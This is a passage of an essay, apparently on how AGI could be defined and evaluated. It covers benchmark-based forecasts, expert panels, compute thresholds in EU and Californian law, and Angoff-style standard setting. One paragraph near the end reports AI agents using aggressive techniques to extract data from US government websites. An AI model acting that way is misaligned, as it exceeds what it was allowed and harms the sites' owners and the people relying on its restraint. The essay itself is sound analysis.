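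The system must also be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game, so a bundle of four separate programs would not qualify.

AI systems have since met parts of this list. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the required level, and 87.5 per cent on a standard set of Winograd schemas, just below the level required for that test. GPT-4.5 later fooled interrogators in most of Jones and Bergen's games, but the Loebner Prize had ended by then. Go-Explore, a program from Uber's AI laboratory, got through the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2018, but it needed far more than 100 hours of play and couldn't hold a conversation.

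The limit on SAT exams in the training data is probably the most troublesome condition now. In 2020 it was a reasonable way to stop a system from memorising the answers, but companies train their current models on much of the public internet, which contains many old exams. A strict reading of the rule could disqualify a system that solves research problems in mathematics because its training data included too many of these exams. The question could also stay open only because nobody tests a capable model on an old Atari game.

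The rule could also produce a false yes. None of the four tests requires the system to remember what it learned the day before, or to do any job. Metaculus calls the system only "weakly" general, but headlines about the forecast are likely to drop that word.

Marcus and Brundage chose much harder tasks for a bet they made in December 2024 about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

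1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and explain the characters' motives.
2. Do the same with a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
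8. Write screenplays good enough to win an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also with little or no help.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

The pass mark of eight makes this test harder than it looks. Seven of the ten tasks call for ordinary or professional skill, and the other three (the seventh, eighth and ninth) call for work at the level of a major prize. To pass, a system must complete at least one of those three, even if it completes all the others. Hardly any human could pass, so a machine that failed might still match most people at most things.

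It is hard to decide what counts toward the eight. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to judge whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, and the prize's juries often disagree. Words such as "almost any" also leave room for argument, as does "bug-free", because a 10,000-line program can run for years before somebody finds a bug.

Astra has made progress on at least two of the tasks. According to AGI Society, OpenAI used it to formalize the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which resembles the tenth task, and its near-perfect run on the small grid games of ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth. It would be premature to count either task as done, because the tenth covers any proof in the literature and the fourth covers almost any video game.

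### Forecasts that depend on what experts think

A panel of experts can take new kinds of evidence into account, whereas a list of tests goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, asks its panel of AI experts how likely it is that most panellists will agree that AGI exists by a given date. The institute can settle this by polling the panellists, so it doesn't have to decide in advance which benchmark will matter in 2040.

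A majority can be much more reliable than any one panellist if their mistakes are independent. If each of 101 panellists independently has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly, the majority is correct about 98 per cent of the time. But experts read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, so their mistakes aren't independent. If an impressive product launch misled most of them in the same way, adding more panellists would help very little.

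The calculation also assumes there is a correct answer. If panellists mean different things by AGI, as Agüera y Arcas and Bach do, a vote would mainly show which meaning was more common on the panel. FRI can reduce this problem by giving everyone the same definition, but panellists still have to decide whether a system meets it.

The choice of panellists matters too. If 48 of 100 members think AGI exists, and five believers replace five retiring sceptics, the count rises to 53 and the question resolves as yes, even though neither AI nor anyone's opinion has changed. An organiser can guard against this by fixing the membership in advance or by requiring a majority in two consecutive rounds. Panellists who have publicly predicted that AGI was decades away may also be slow to announce that it has arrived.

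Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University in North Carolina, set a vaguer condition. In autumn 2023 it asked experts and analysts whether there would be "scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved". Of the 231 who answered its questions on AGI, 45 per cent thought this likely and 49 per cent unlikely, a difference of about nine people. The other 6 per cent didn't know.

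The published question doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree. This matters little in an opinion survey, where nobody has to pay out in 2040, but it would be a serious flaw in a bet, because one side could call 70 per cent agreement a consensus and the other could insist on 95. Consensus also tends to come late. If researchers kept arguing about consciousness, the answer could remain no for ten years after a machine became able to do everything an educated adult can.

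The 45 per cent who said yes may therefore have been predicting both that the technology would arrive and that scientists would agree on what to call it. A respondent who was certain the technology would arrive but gave agreement even odds would have had no good reason to choose either answer. In autumn 2026 agreement still looks a long way off, since researchers haven't even agreed on a test.

### Laws that avoid the word

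Legislators have mostly not used the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines, roughly, as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition doesn't mention human ability, so the model behind an ordinary chatbot can qualify even if nobody would call it AGI.

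"Significant generality" is vague too, so the European Commission has published guidelines with a rough test. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that is only good at chess doesn't count, however much computing went into it.

The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate the number before training begins, with a common rule of thumb:

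training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, training takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold.

The Act's computing-power threshold creates only a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users, and can change the threshold as the technology develops.

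California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers of these models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

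These are proxies: they are easy to check and tend to go along with what legislators care about. Training computation is a reasonable proxy because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold covers a shrinking share of dangerous models. It also misses improvements made after training. For example, changing the harness greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing its training computation.

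Revenue has little to do with what a model can do. Legislators sensibly use it to spare small companies from paperwork, but a laboratory with billions in investment and no product to sell might have no revenue, and would escape the strictest duties in both states even if it had the most capable model in the world. California's legislators seem to expect the law's numbers to become outdated, since it requires a state agency to review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

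None of these three laws defines AGI or superintelligence. Some other statute might, but none in force appears to impose a duty that begins when a system becomes either. The American defence authorization act for 2026 mentions AGI as a subject for a Pentagon committee on future AI to study, which the committee can do without deciding whether AGI has arrived. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined artificial superintelligence, partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. If a law used that definition, regulators would have to decide what "most" means, as Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to.

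### When the rules give different answers

Rules based on measurement, a panel's vote or a proxy could give three different answers about the same system. Suppose a small company trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and it does most office work better than professionals. Nobody has tried it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the Metaculus question stays open. An expert panel might well vote that it is AGI. Its training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so neither the European presumption nor the Californian rules for frontier models apply.

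Suppose a large company spends 2 × 10²⁶ operations on a model that disappoints. It fails the Metaculus tests and the panel ignores it, but it exceeds the thresholds in both Europe and California. For a regulator, this second mistake is fairly minor. The company has to write some unnecessary reports, and in Europe it can ask for an exemption from the heavier duties. The first mistake is worse, which is why the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold matters.

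A regulator can correct mistakes like these later by adding or removing duties. The parties to a contract would find that much harder, because a wrong verdict may already have ended a licence or moved billions of dollars. They need to agree beforehand on a rule that matches what they are paying for. A licence to 2032 protects Microsoft against losing access to a useful model, if that is what it wanted. If OpenAI wanted to keep an extremely powerful system out of the wrong hands, it would have done better to list the dangerous abilities and have someone test for them than to rely on the word AGI.

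## Should evaluation target public expectations or technical thresholds?

The parties to a contract can list the abilities that matter to them without using the term AGI. A company announcing a product usually wants to use the term because of what people take it to mean. Anyone who has to check the announcement could hold the company to what the public expects of AGI or to a specified score on a particular test. There are good arguments for each standard, and some people would rather use neither.

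### What the word promises

Most people who hear that a company has built AGI will never read the company's definition. They will act on their understanding of the word's ordinary meaning. If the company's definition is weaker, the company benefits from the ordinary meaning without having to meet it.

Ng presents his test as a response to inflated expectations of AGI. Companies that promise AGI within a few quarters, he says, usually set a much lower bar than doing "any intellectual task that a human can". He has seen such promises mislead high-school students into avoiding subjects they think AGI will soon make pointless, and chief executives into choosing projects that assume AI will be far more capable in a year or two than it is likely to be. He fears that inflated expectations will create an investment bubble, so he would be pleased if every current system failed the test.

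Ng runs an education company and benefits when students keep studying, but the harm he describes is plausible. Taipei Times (2025) cites a prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. By 2025 the United States had a shortage of radiologists, so a medical student who believed Hinton may have given up a good career. But Hinton's forecast was very specific and didn't depend on the word AGI. Holding companies to the ordinary meaning of AGI would prevent only the exaggerations that rely on that word.

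A more serious difficulty is that the public may not have a settled expectation of AGI. Musser begins his article on AGI with HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films, and many people probably first met the idea in those films. Others will have read something like CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026), which describes AGI as AI that has reached a human level of learning, reasoning and cognitive performance. Film-goers may expect a machine with a will of its own, while readers of the glossary may expect one that learns as a person does, and a company can't be held to both expectations.

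Ng's side can reply that the vagueness is the company's problem. The company chose "AGI" over "our most capable model", presumably because the word makes people expect more, and a survey with a control group could measure how much more. If people's expectations vary widely, that is a reason to leave the word out of the announcement rather than define AGI as whatever the product does.

This reply seems right for advertising. It works less well for deciding when AGI has arrived, because people who expect AGI to resemble HAL would not be alerted by a dull program that does most office work better than they do.

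### A say in the standard

The other argument for involving the public is about legitimacy. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call intelligence a "thick" concept, like health, because calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and partly approves of it. The people who want to build AGI expect it to affect almost everyone, yet the definitions come mostly from technical experts who already have power over the technology. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that the people affected should help decide what counts as intelligence. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, adds that labour unions have had little input, although transforming labour is one of the few goals that most people in the field agree on.

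*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can say it has arrived.

However, people affected by something aren't necessarily good at specifying it. Airline passengers have a stake in the strength of a wing, but nobody asks them to choose the safety margin. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that specialist knowledge is indispensable, and they don't want a referendum on every question. They suggest involving the public through elected representatives or through citizens' assemblies like the one Ireland held on climate change, in which selected members of the public debate an issue. Airline passengers already have a similar indirect say, because the regulators who approve the wing answer to a government that passengers can vote out.

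But the argument from legitimacy supports giving the public a say in the standard, for example through a citizens' assembly, much more than it supports taking the meaning of "AGI" from a poll. What people expect the word to mean can differ from the standard they want applied. A nurse might think that AGI means a talking robot and still want the standard to depend on whether a system can safely run a ward at night.

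### A line that stays put

Technical thresholds are attractive because people who disagree about AGI can still agree on a test result. Two laboratories that run the same tasks with the same test harness should get nearly the same score, and if they don't, they can look for the mistake. Two citizens' panels, by contrast, can disagree without either having made a mistake.

A tester can also fix the threshold before anyone sees the results. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that AI researchers often confuse exploratory work, which looks for interesting patterns, with confirmatory work, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand. It argues that a vague goal like AGI makes this worse, because it is hard to tell what anyone claims to have confirmed.

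Suppose a system that isn't AGI has a 5 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests by luck. If the company has to name the test in advance, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false success. That chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, if the company can choose the test afterwards, because it then needs to pass only one of the 20.

A written threshold also stays the same whatever is in the news, whereas people can change what they mean by AGI within a single conversation. Salvaggio describes an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, began by describing AGI as a system that does basically anything a person can do behind a computer, but better. They ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio says would include calculators and automated telephone switchboards.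 If two well-informed people can't keep to one definition in an interview, the general public is unlikely to do so during a product launch.

Developers can still aim at a fixed target. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that defining AGI by benchmarks encourages companies to build systems that beat the benchmarks but are not necessarily useful. A tester can publish the required score and keep the tasks secret, as Ng would, but this makes the test somewhat less repeatable.

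### Whose values are in the threshold?

Even a perfectly repeatable test can rest on contestable choices about what to measure. Google DeepMind's grid of levels leaves out physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this mysterious, since physical tasks are no harder to turn into tests, and they think the omission ranks mental work above physical work. OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work, which implies that other work matters less. Legg and Hutter's measure credits a system for achieving its goals, but not for questioning whether they are worth achieving. Two laboratories could therefore get the same result from a test that ignores the work of a home carer.

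A standard can also change the thing it measures. Social scientists have observed that organisations rearrange their work around measures such as grain grades and university rankings, which after a while seem natural. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give an example close to AGI, the levels of driving automation that inspired DeepMind's grid. The engineers who wrote the levels said they wanted to simplify communication, but critics have argued that the levels also promoted one vision of the future of transport, in which cars drive themselves and experts lead. A well-known threshold for AGI would probably steer research money towards whatever it measured.

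Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that publishing a threshold with the reasons for it is enough to let anyone who dislikes the choices object. They cite research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where developed countries supplied 89 per cent of government reviews of the summary for policymakers. Explaining the choice of figures does little for people without training in carbon accounting, who can't work out how different choices would have changed the report. A trade union that received a 90-page protocol for an AGI test would be in much the same position, unless it could pay someone to rerun the results with different weights.

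Technical thresholds aren't neutral, but every standard embeds values. Even a limit on how hot a kettle's handle may get does so, and few people conclude that kettles should have no standards. The values in a technical threshold are a good reason to change who chooses it and to give outsiders the money and expertise to challenge it, but they don't weaken the case for writing it down. Public expectations aren't neutral either, since a poll would embed the values of the majority. If 70 per cent of respondents said that AGI must be able to walk, people who use wheelchairs might reasonably object that walking has nothing to do with intelligence.

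### Should people stop using the term?

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer businesses and governments to stop treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because the explosion was unmistakable and had an immediate effect on the war. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be unmistakable or to have an immediate effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every kind of AGI definition fails for practical purposes. The Charter's definition, for example, describes the state of the world rather than the properties of a system. Whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on patients, which a laboratory test cannot determine. A definition based on humanlike thinking is impractical because nobody can observe a system's inner workings well enough to apply it. Benchmark results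 are observable, but a high score may not carry over to real work. Even a very capable system would take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI should have no implications for businesses or policymakers.

At the time this wasn't quite true. Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay in 2025, when a declaration of AGI by OpenAI could still have cost Microsoft a great deal under their contract. They could answer that the declaration mattered because of the contract, not the technology, and the companies' later decision to remove the clause somewhat supports that. Their forecast of slow change is harder to judge. They were writing about o3, a much weaker model than Astra, and they concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human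 help. They want early warnings of that, but they point out that reaching AGI would be the wrong warning sign, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, whose 16 authors include all three from *Unsocial Intelligence*, makes a similar case to researchers. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, where people use the same word and assume they share a goal. Another is "generality debt", where developers who promise a tool that can do everything can put off deciding what it is for, and the decision gets harder the longer they delay.

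The paper accepts that some careful definitions help, but argues that a better definition wouldn't solve these problems, because the term "AGI" now carries so much cultural weight that even a good definition would feed the hype. It recommends many specific goals instead. If the field must have a single goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but at least as hard to test for as AGI. Many researchers seem to share these priorities. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that Salvaggio cites, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. That option is hard to vote against, though, so the figure may exaggerate their dislike of AGI as a goal.

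The practical problem with abandoning the term is that other people keep using it. In *AGI considered harmful*, Milan finds it weird that everyone now says AGI isn't well specified and then discusses when it will arrive. According to CBS News, Altman said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term". The following year, his company's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Researchers can give up AGI as a goal without losing much, but if careful people also stop assessing claims about AGI, they leave the term to people with a commercial interest in it.

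### Getting closer to a vague place

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when it still had the power to declare AGI, thinks the term was once useful but no longer is. In a 2026 essay she describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, when every AI system did one narrow thing, the term didn't need to be more precise. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Because AI abilities are so uneven, years could separate the first definition that a system meets from the last.

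In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly compared AGI to a vague destination that needs a sharper definition as one gets closer. A driver leaving Madrid can head for "the Alps", but she has to choose a valley somewhere around Geneva.

Irving's comparison suggests sharpening the definition, whereas Toner would mostly drop the word and name the particular change that the speaker has in mind. Her examples come with reasons to care about them:

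- Fully automated AI research could lead to an explosion in AI abilities.
- AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needed people to supply its energy and chips could do without them.
- Conscious AI would change how people ought to treat it.

This is good advice, especially for anyone writing a forecast or a law, but Toner's milestones are also vague. "As adaptable as people" does not specify which people, and "fully automated" leaves open whether a manager who approves the computing budget counts as human involvement. When systems come close to these milestones, someone will have to define them more precisely, just as Irving recommends for AGI. The two approaches may then differ mainly in whether people still call the result AGI.

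### Several definitions side by side

Another option is to accept that AGI has several meanings and report on all of them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this with unemployment, publishing six rates every month. The narrowest counts only people who have been out of work for at least 15 weeks, and the broadest includes part-time workers who want full-time jobs. Few economists argue about which rate is the true one. Similarly, an evaluator could report separately whether a system learns as efficiently as people, whether it outperforms them at most paid work, and whether it matches a well-educated adult on every mental ability.

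This would suit a society in which people want different things from AI, the same reason the paper on north-star goals gives for having many research goals. It would also make a claim such as Brockman's much easier to discuss, because a critic could ask which meaning he had in mind.

The analogy with unemployment fails because of who does the reporting. One agency calculates all six unemployment rates and can't leave out an embarrassing one, whereas an AI company can quote only the definition that its system meets, and a headline has no room for the others. An evaluator could limit this selective reporting by fixing the list of definitions before testing and publishing every result. But people who need a single verdict, such as the parties to a contract, can't use several.

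### Does the purpose decide?

Perhaps the right target depends on how the result will be used. Google DeepMind offered its grid as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that one standard could be best for all three purposes. They also draw on inductive risk, the idea from the philosophy of science that the evidence needed to accept a claim should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

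For a yes-or-no verdict, a simple formula expresses this idea. An evaluator who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should say yes when:

chance that the system qualifies > cost of a wrong yes ÷ (cost of a wrong yes + cost of a wrong no)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a chance of just over 50 per cent is enough. The costs differ a good deal between purposes:

| Purpose | A wrong yes | A wrong no | What the verdict needs most |
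|---|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | People give up careers and projects that still make sense | People prepare for work that is about to disappear | A match with what people take the word to mean |
| Settling a contract | Money goes to the wrong party | The same money stays with the wrong party | A final answer on a known date |
| Resolving a forecast | Some forecasters lose unfairly | Other forecasters lose unfairly | A rule that everyone knew beforehand |
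| Triggering safeguards | Unnecessary delay and expense | A dangerous system runs without protection | An early answer |

Forecasters can work with even a very odd rule if they know what it is. If it requires a test they expect nobody to run, they can predict a late date and be right. But the date will mislead readers who take a prediction about the rule for a prediction about AGI.

Testing whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar job as a new employee would serve two of these purposes. The result would help determine whether OpenAI should call Astra AGI in public. It would also inform safeguards, such as limits on what Astra can reach on the internet, because a system that can teach itself new skills is harder to contain.

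For the public announcement, the evaluator should test the product as customers get it. For some customers, Astra's 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness is a better guide than its 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The 99.9 per cent is more relevant for the safeguards, where the evaluator should use the best harness anyone could build, because the most dangerous user may have built it.

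Suppose the evaluator estimates from this and other evidence that Astra has a 30 per cent chance of being able to learn a job as the product is sold to customers, and a 50 per cent chance with the best harness. (These chances and the ratios below are invented.) If wrongly telling the public that AGI has arrived is four times as bad as wrongly denying it, the chance must be above 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80 per cent, so Astra doesn't qualify. If missing a dangerous system is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, safeguards should start once the chance is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent, and both estimates exceed that.

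OpenAI would then have to treat Astra as a system that may learn like a person, but could not advertise it as one that does. These requirements can be consistent, just as someone can take an umbrella without being willing to bet on rain. The verdicts depend less on the harness than on the consequences of being wrong, and both would have been the same if the evaluator's two probabilities had been swapped.

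An evaluation's purpose determines how much evidence to demand, but not what qualifies as AGI. For safeguards, the ability to learn a job is only a rough proxy for danger, and specific dangerous abilities would be better triggers. CBS News describes a report by the research laboratory Transluce on AI agents that used aggressive techniques to get data from US government websites. People could see that those agents needed restraining without deciding whether they were AGI. Of the four purposes, only informing the public seems to require measuring what people expect of something called AGI. The other three need a clear threshold, which often doesn't have to involve the term.

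People with the same purpose can also disagree about how serious an error would be. An investor considering AI shares and a student considering a law degree both want to be well informed, but after a false positive the investor may lose some money and the student several years.

People also use verdicts outside the purposes they were made for, as happened with the $100 billion profit condition. If an arbitrator ruled that a system was "AGI for the purposes of clause 4", most newspapers would probably report that it was AGI without mentioning the clause.

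### Letting the public set the promise

For public announcements, evaluation could combine public expectations with technical thresholds. A rule based on public opinion, such as "two-thirds of a representative sample call the system AGI", is itself a technical threshold. The public could also say what they expect of a system called AGI, and specialists could turn those expectations into tests.

Egg labels already work roughly like this. Shoppers expect free-range hens to go outdoors but have no view on how many square metres each hen should have. European Union rules require at least four.

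For AGI, the procedure might have three steps:

1. A survey or a citizens' panel establishes which abilities people think the word promises.
2. Specialists write a test for each ability.
3. A new sample of the public watches what systems that passed and failed can actually do, and says whether the tests captured what people meant.

Suppose most people say that AGI should be able to learn a new job. To test this, specialists might draw 30 occupations at random, give the system and some human beginners the same week of training in each, and compare their work. But the public didn't specify how long the training should last, and that choice could decide the result. An hour would favour a machine that can read a manual in seconds, while six months would favour people, who remember mistakes they made months earlier.

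The specialists may also be tempted to choose tests because they are cheap. If they turn "learn a new job" into "solve an unfamiliar puzzle game", the tests will be tidy but only weakly linked to what was promised. The third step is meant to catch this, but organisers would probably cut it first if money ran short.

There is no test for some promises, such as having feelings. The specialists would have to leave these out of the standard and say so prominently. That might disappoint the people they consulted, but it would be better than inventing a test.

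Combining majority answers about separate abilities can produce a standard that most people don't hold. Suppose 60 per cent of people think AGI must do office work, 60 per cent think it must do physical work, and 60 per cent think it must learn new jobs. Each requirement has majority support, but if the three opinions are unrelated, only about 22 per cent of people (0.6³) think AGI requires all three. Organisers can avoid this by asking people about whole systems, as in the experiment with imaginary systems, instead of about one ability at a time.

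Finally, a standard can stop matching public expectations after both have been agreed. During outbreaks of bird flu, governments have ordered farmers to keep their hens indoors, and European rules have let the eggs keep the free-range label for months, so a shopper who pictured hens in a field was wrong. An AGI standard would need a date and a new survey of public expectations every few years.

Even if all of this went well, the specialists would still have to decide in how many of the 30 occupations the system must match the human beginners. The public probably has no view on whether the number should be 20 or 28, and the specialists can't work it out from their expertise in testing.

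## How could a pass mark be set when people disagree?

Medical schools and licensing boards face a version of the 20-or-28 problem with every examination. An exam paper doesn't show how many correct answers make someone fit to practise, so they ask a panel of judges and combine the judges' answers into one pass mark, a process called standard setting. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes this as policy-making rather than a mathematical technique. That seems right, although the process involves some arithmetic.

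### The Angoff method

One widely used procedure is the Angoff method:

1. The organisers describe a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. Each judge works alone and estimates this candidate's chance of success on every task.
3. The organisers add up each judge's estimates, which gives the pass mark that judge would set.
4. They average the judges' pass marks.
5. In the modified version, the judges see each other's estimates, usually discuss them, and then estimate again.

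In an invented example, five judges propose pass marks for a test of 100 tasks worth one point each. One judge thinks a borderline candidate has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the 40 easy tasks, 70 per cent for each of the 40 moderate ones and 30 per cent for each of the 20 hard ones. The candidate should score about 36 + 28 + 6 = 70, so this judge proposes a pass mark of 70. The other four use the same method and propose 62, 74, 80 and 89. The mean of the five proposals is 75.

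Five different judges would probably have produced a different mean. The standard error estimates how much it would vary from panel to panel:

standard error = standard deviation of the judges' marks ÷ √(number of judges)

The standard deviation, which measures how far apart the judges are, is about 10.2, so the standard error of the mean is 10.2 ÷ √5, or about 4.6 points. With fifty judges and the same spread, it would be about 1.4. The mean would be more precise, but the judges would disagree as much as before, with some still wanting a pass mark of 62 and others 89.

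Real judges differ about as much. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates judged a 120-question exam. They had two hours of training, the correct answers and the students' past grades, but their pass marks still ran from 59 to 81 per cent, with a mean of 69 and an error of 2.3 points. If the students' scores followed a bell curve, the most lenient teacher would have passed about 85 per cent of them and the strictest about a third.

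The pass mark also depends on the method used to set it. Korean licensing exams have traditionally used a fixed pass mark of 60 per cent. In *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, Yim and Shin (2020) asked 16 nursing professors to judge two mock exams, and their judgements gave pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* reports that one method gave a pass mark of 198 points for the Korean medical exam and another gave 204, compared with 192 under the 60 per cent rule.

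Discussion makes a panel look more united. The five judges might now give 70, 73, 75, 77 and 80, which have the same mean as before but much less spread. They may have learned from each other, or the more timid ones may have given in. Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels so that they could set the correct pass mark in advance and measure how close each panel came to it. A second round made practically no difference to accuracy, and the judges' level of agreement explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. They also cite an experiment with real judges, in which discussion brought the judges' estimates closer to each other but not to candidates' actual performance. Discussion is probably more useful when the judges also see real test results, as the Korean medical study recommends.

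### When the judges mean different things

Averaging judges' pass marks makes sense when they are all estimating the same number and some guess too high and others too low, like people guessing the weight of a pig. Shulruf and colleagues assumed this in their simulation, where every exam has one true pass mark and the errors of strict and lenient judges roughly cancel out. They acknowledge that nobody can know the true pass mark of a real exam.

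Judges setting a pass mark for AGI may not be estimating the same number. One may think that AGI has to learn as a person does, and another that doing office work is enough. If half of a panel says 60 for this kind of reason and the other half says 90, the mean is 75, which no judge chose. Adding more judges would make the mean more precise, but it still wouldn't represent any judge's opinion.

The organisers could instead publish how many judges each score would satisfy. In the first example, a system that scores 78 satisfies three of the five judges, and one that scores 85 satisfies four. A yes-or-no verdict would then need a rule such as "at least two-thirds of the judges", which puts the pass mark at 80 instead of 75. That rule is arbitrary too, but readers can see how many judges it overrules, which a mean doesn't show.

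### The candidate nobody has met

Several parts of standard setting carry over easily to AGI. A panel can describe the borderline candidate and set the pass mark before any system takes the test. Judging task by task also helps to show where judges disagree. If two judges are 27 points apart, the organisers can look for the tasks that caused the gap, and may find that the judges read the instructions differently.

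The borderline candidate is much harder to carry over to AGI, because nobody has seen a system that is just barely AGI. *Angoff anchor statements* points out that the whole procedure depends on the judges' picture of this hypothetical candidate. Every year, medical teachers meet students who barely pass, yet the article on the Korean exam says it is practically impossible to estimate such a student's chance of answering each question correctly.

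Judges can at least assume that a borderline student will get most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong. A machine's strengths and weaknesses are less predictable. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories on the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. One judge might picture a borderline AGI as slightly weak at everything, and another as excellent at most things but with a poor memory. They would then give very different estimates for the same task, even if they were equally strict.

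A partial remedy is to define the borderline candidate as a person, such as the weakest new employee a firm would still keep after a trial period. Former supervisors have known many such employees, and the organisers could check the estimates by giving the tasks to some of these employees. But a machine could reach the same total score by succeeding at quite different tasks, and the panel would still have to agree that such a person is the right comparison for AGI.

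Judges could use the yes/no version of the Angoff method to decide how many of the 30 occupations a system must learn. Each judge would picture a borderline person and say, for each occupation, whether that person would keep up with the other beginners. A judge who says yes 24 times has proposed a pass mark of 24. This is easier than choosing a number between 20 and 28 directly, because the judge considers one occupation at a time.

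Other methods need information that AGI testers don't have. The contrasting-groups method, for example, puts the pass mark where it best separates the scores of candidates known to be competent from the scores of candidates known not to be, but there is no group of machines that everyone accepts as AGI.

### Who should be on the panel?

Specialists are better at estimating how hard a task is, and the public knows better what it expects of AGI. In a simulation, Shulruf and colleagues found that panels of around 15 judges with mixed expertise came closest to the true mark, unless the test was very short. The simulation assumed that experts are stricter than non-experts, so mixing the two would tend to balance the errors. Its support for mixed AGI panels is therefore weaker, because it is unknown whether AI specialists are stricter than the public about AGI.

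The mix of panellists can also decide whether a system passes. If specialists propose 80 on average and members of the public 66, a panel of 15 specialists and five members of the public sets the mark at 76.5. A panel of five specialists and 15 members of the public sets it at 69.5, so a system that scores 73 would fail with the first panel and pass with the second. Publishing the two averages separately would at least stop the organisers from deciding the result unnoticed through their choice of panellists.

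Language models could do the judging much more cheaply. Kassab and colleagues had five of them, including versions of GPT and Claude, judge the same exam. The models' average pass mark was 68.9, almost identical to the teachers', and they agreed with each other more than the teachers did. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and it would be awkward for an AI company's product to help set the pass mark for its next one.

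Even an agreed pass mark needs adjusting, because scores depend partly on chance. Kassab and colleagues lowered theirs by one standard error of measurement, about 4.5 points, which gives borderline students the benefit of the doubt. An evaluator who worries more about wrongly passing a system than wrongly failing it should raise the mark instead. With an equally noisy test, a mark of 75 might become 79.5 for a public announcement and 70.5 for triggering safeguards.

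### One certificate, several levels or a profile

The organisers also have to decide what the certificate will say. Take an invented system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 20 on memory, when the pass mark is 75:

| Form of certificate | What it says about this system | Who could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "AGI" if strengths can offset weaknesses (the average is 83), "not AGI" if every ability must reach 75 | Parties to a contract | Scores of 74 and 76 get opposite verdicts |
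| Graded level | Perhaps "Level 3 of 5" | Someone comparing products quickly | Very different systems can share a level |
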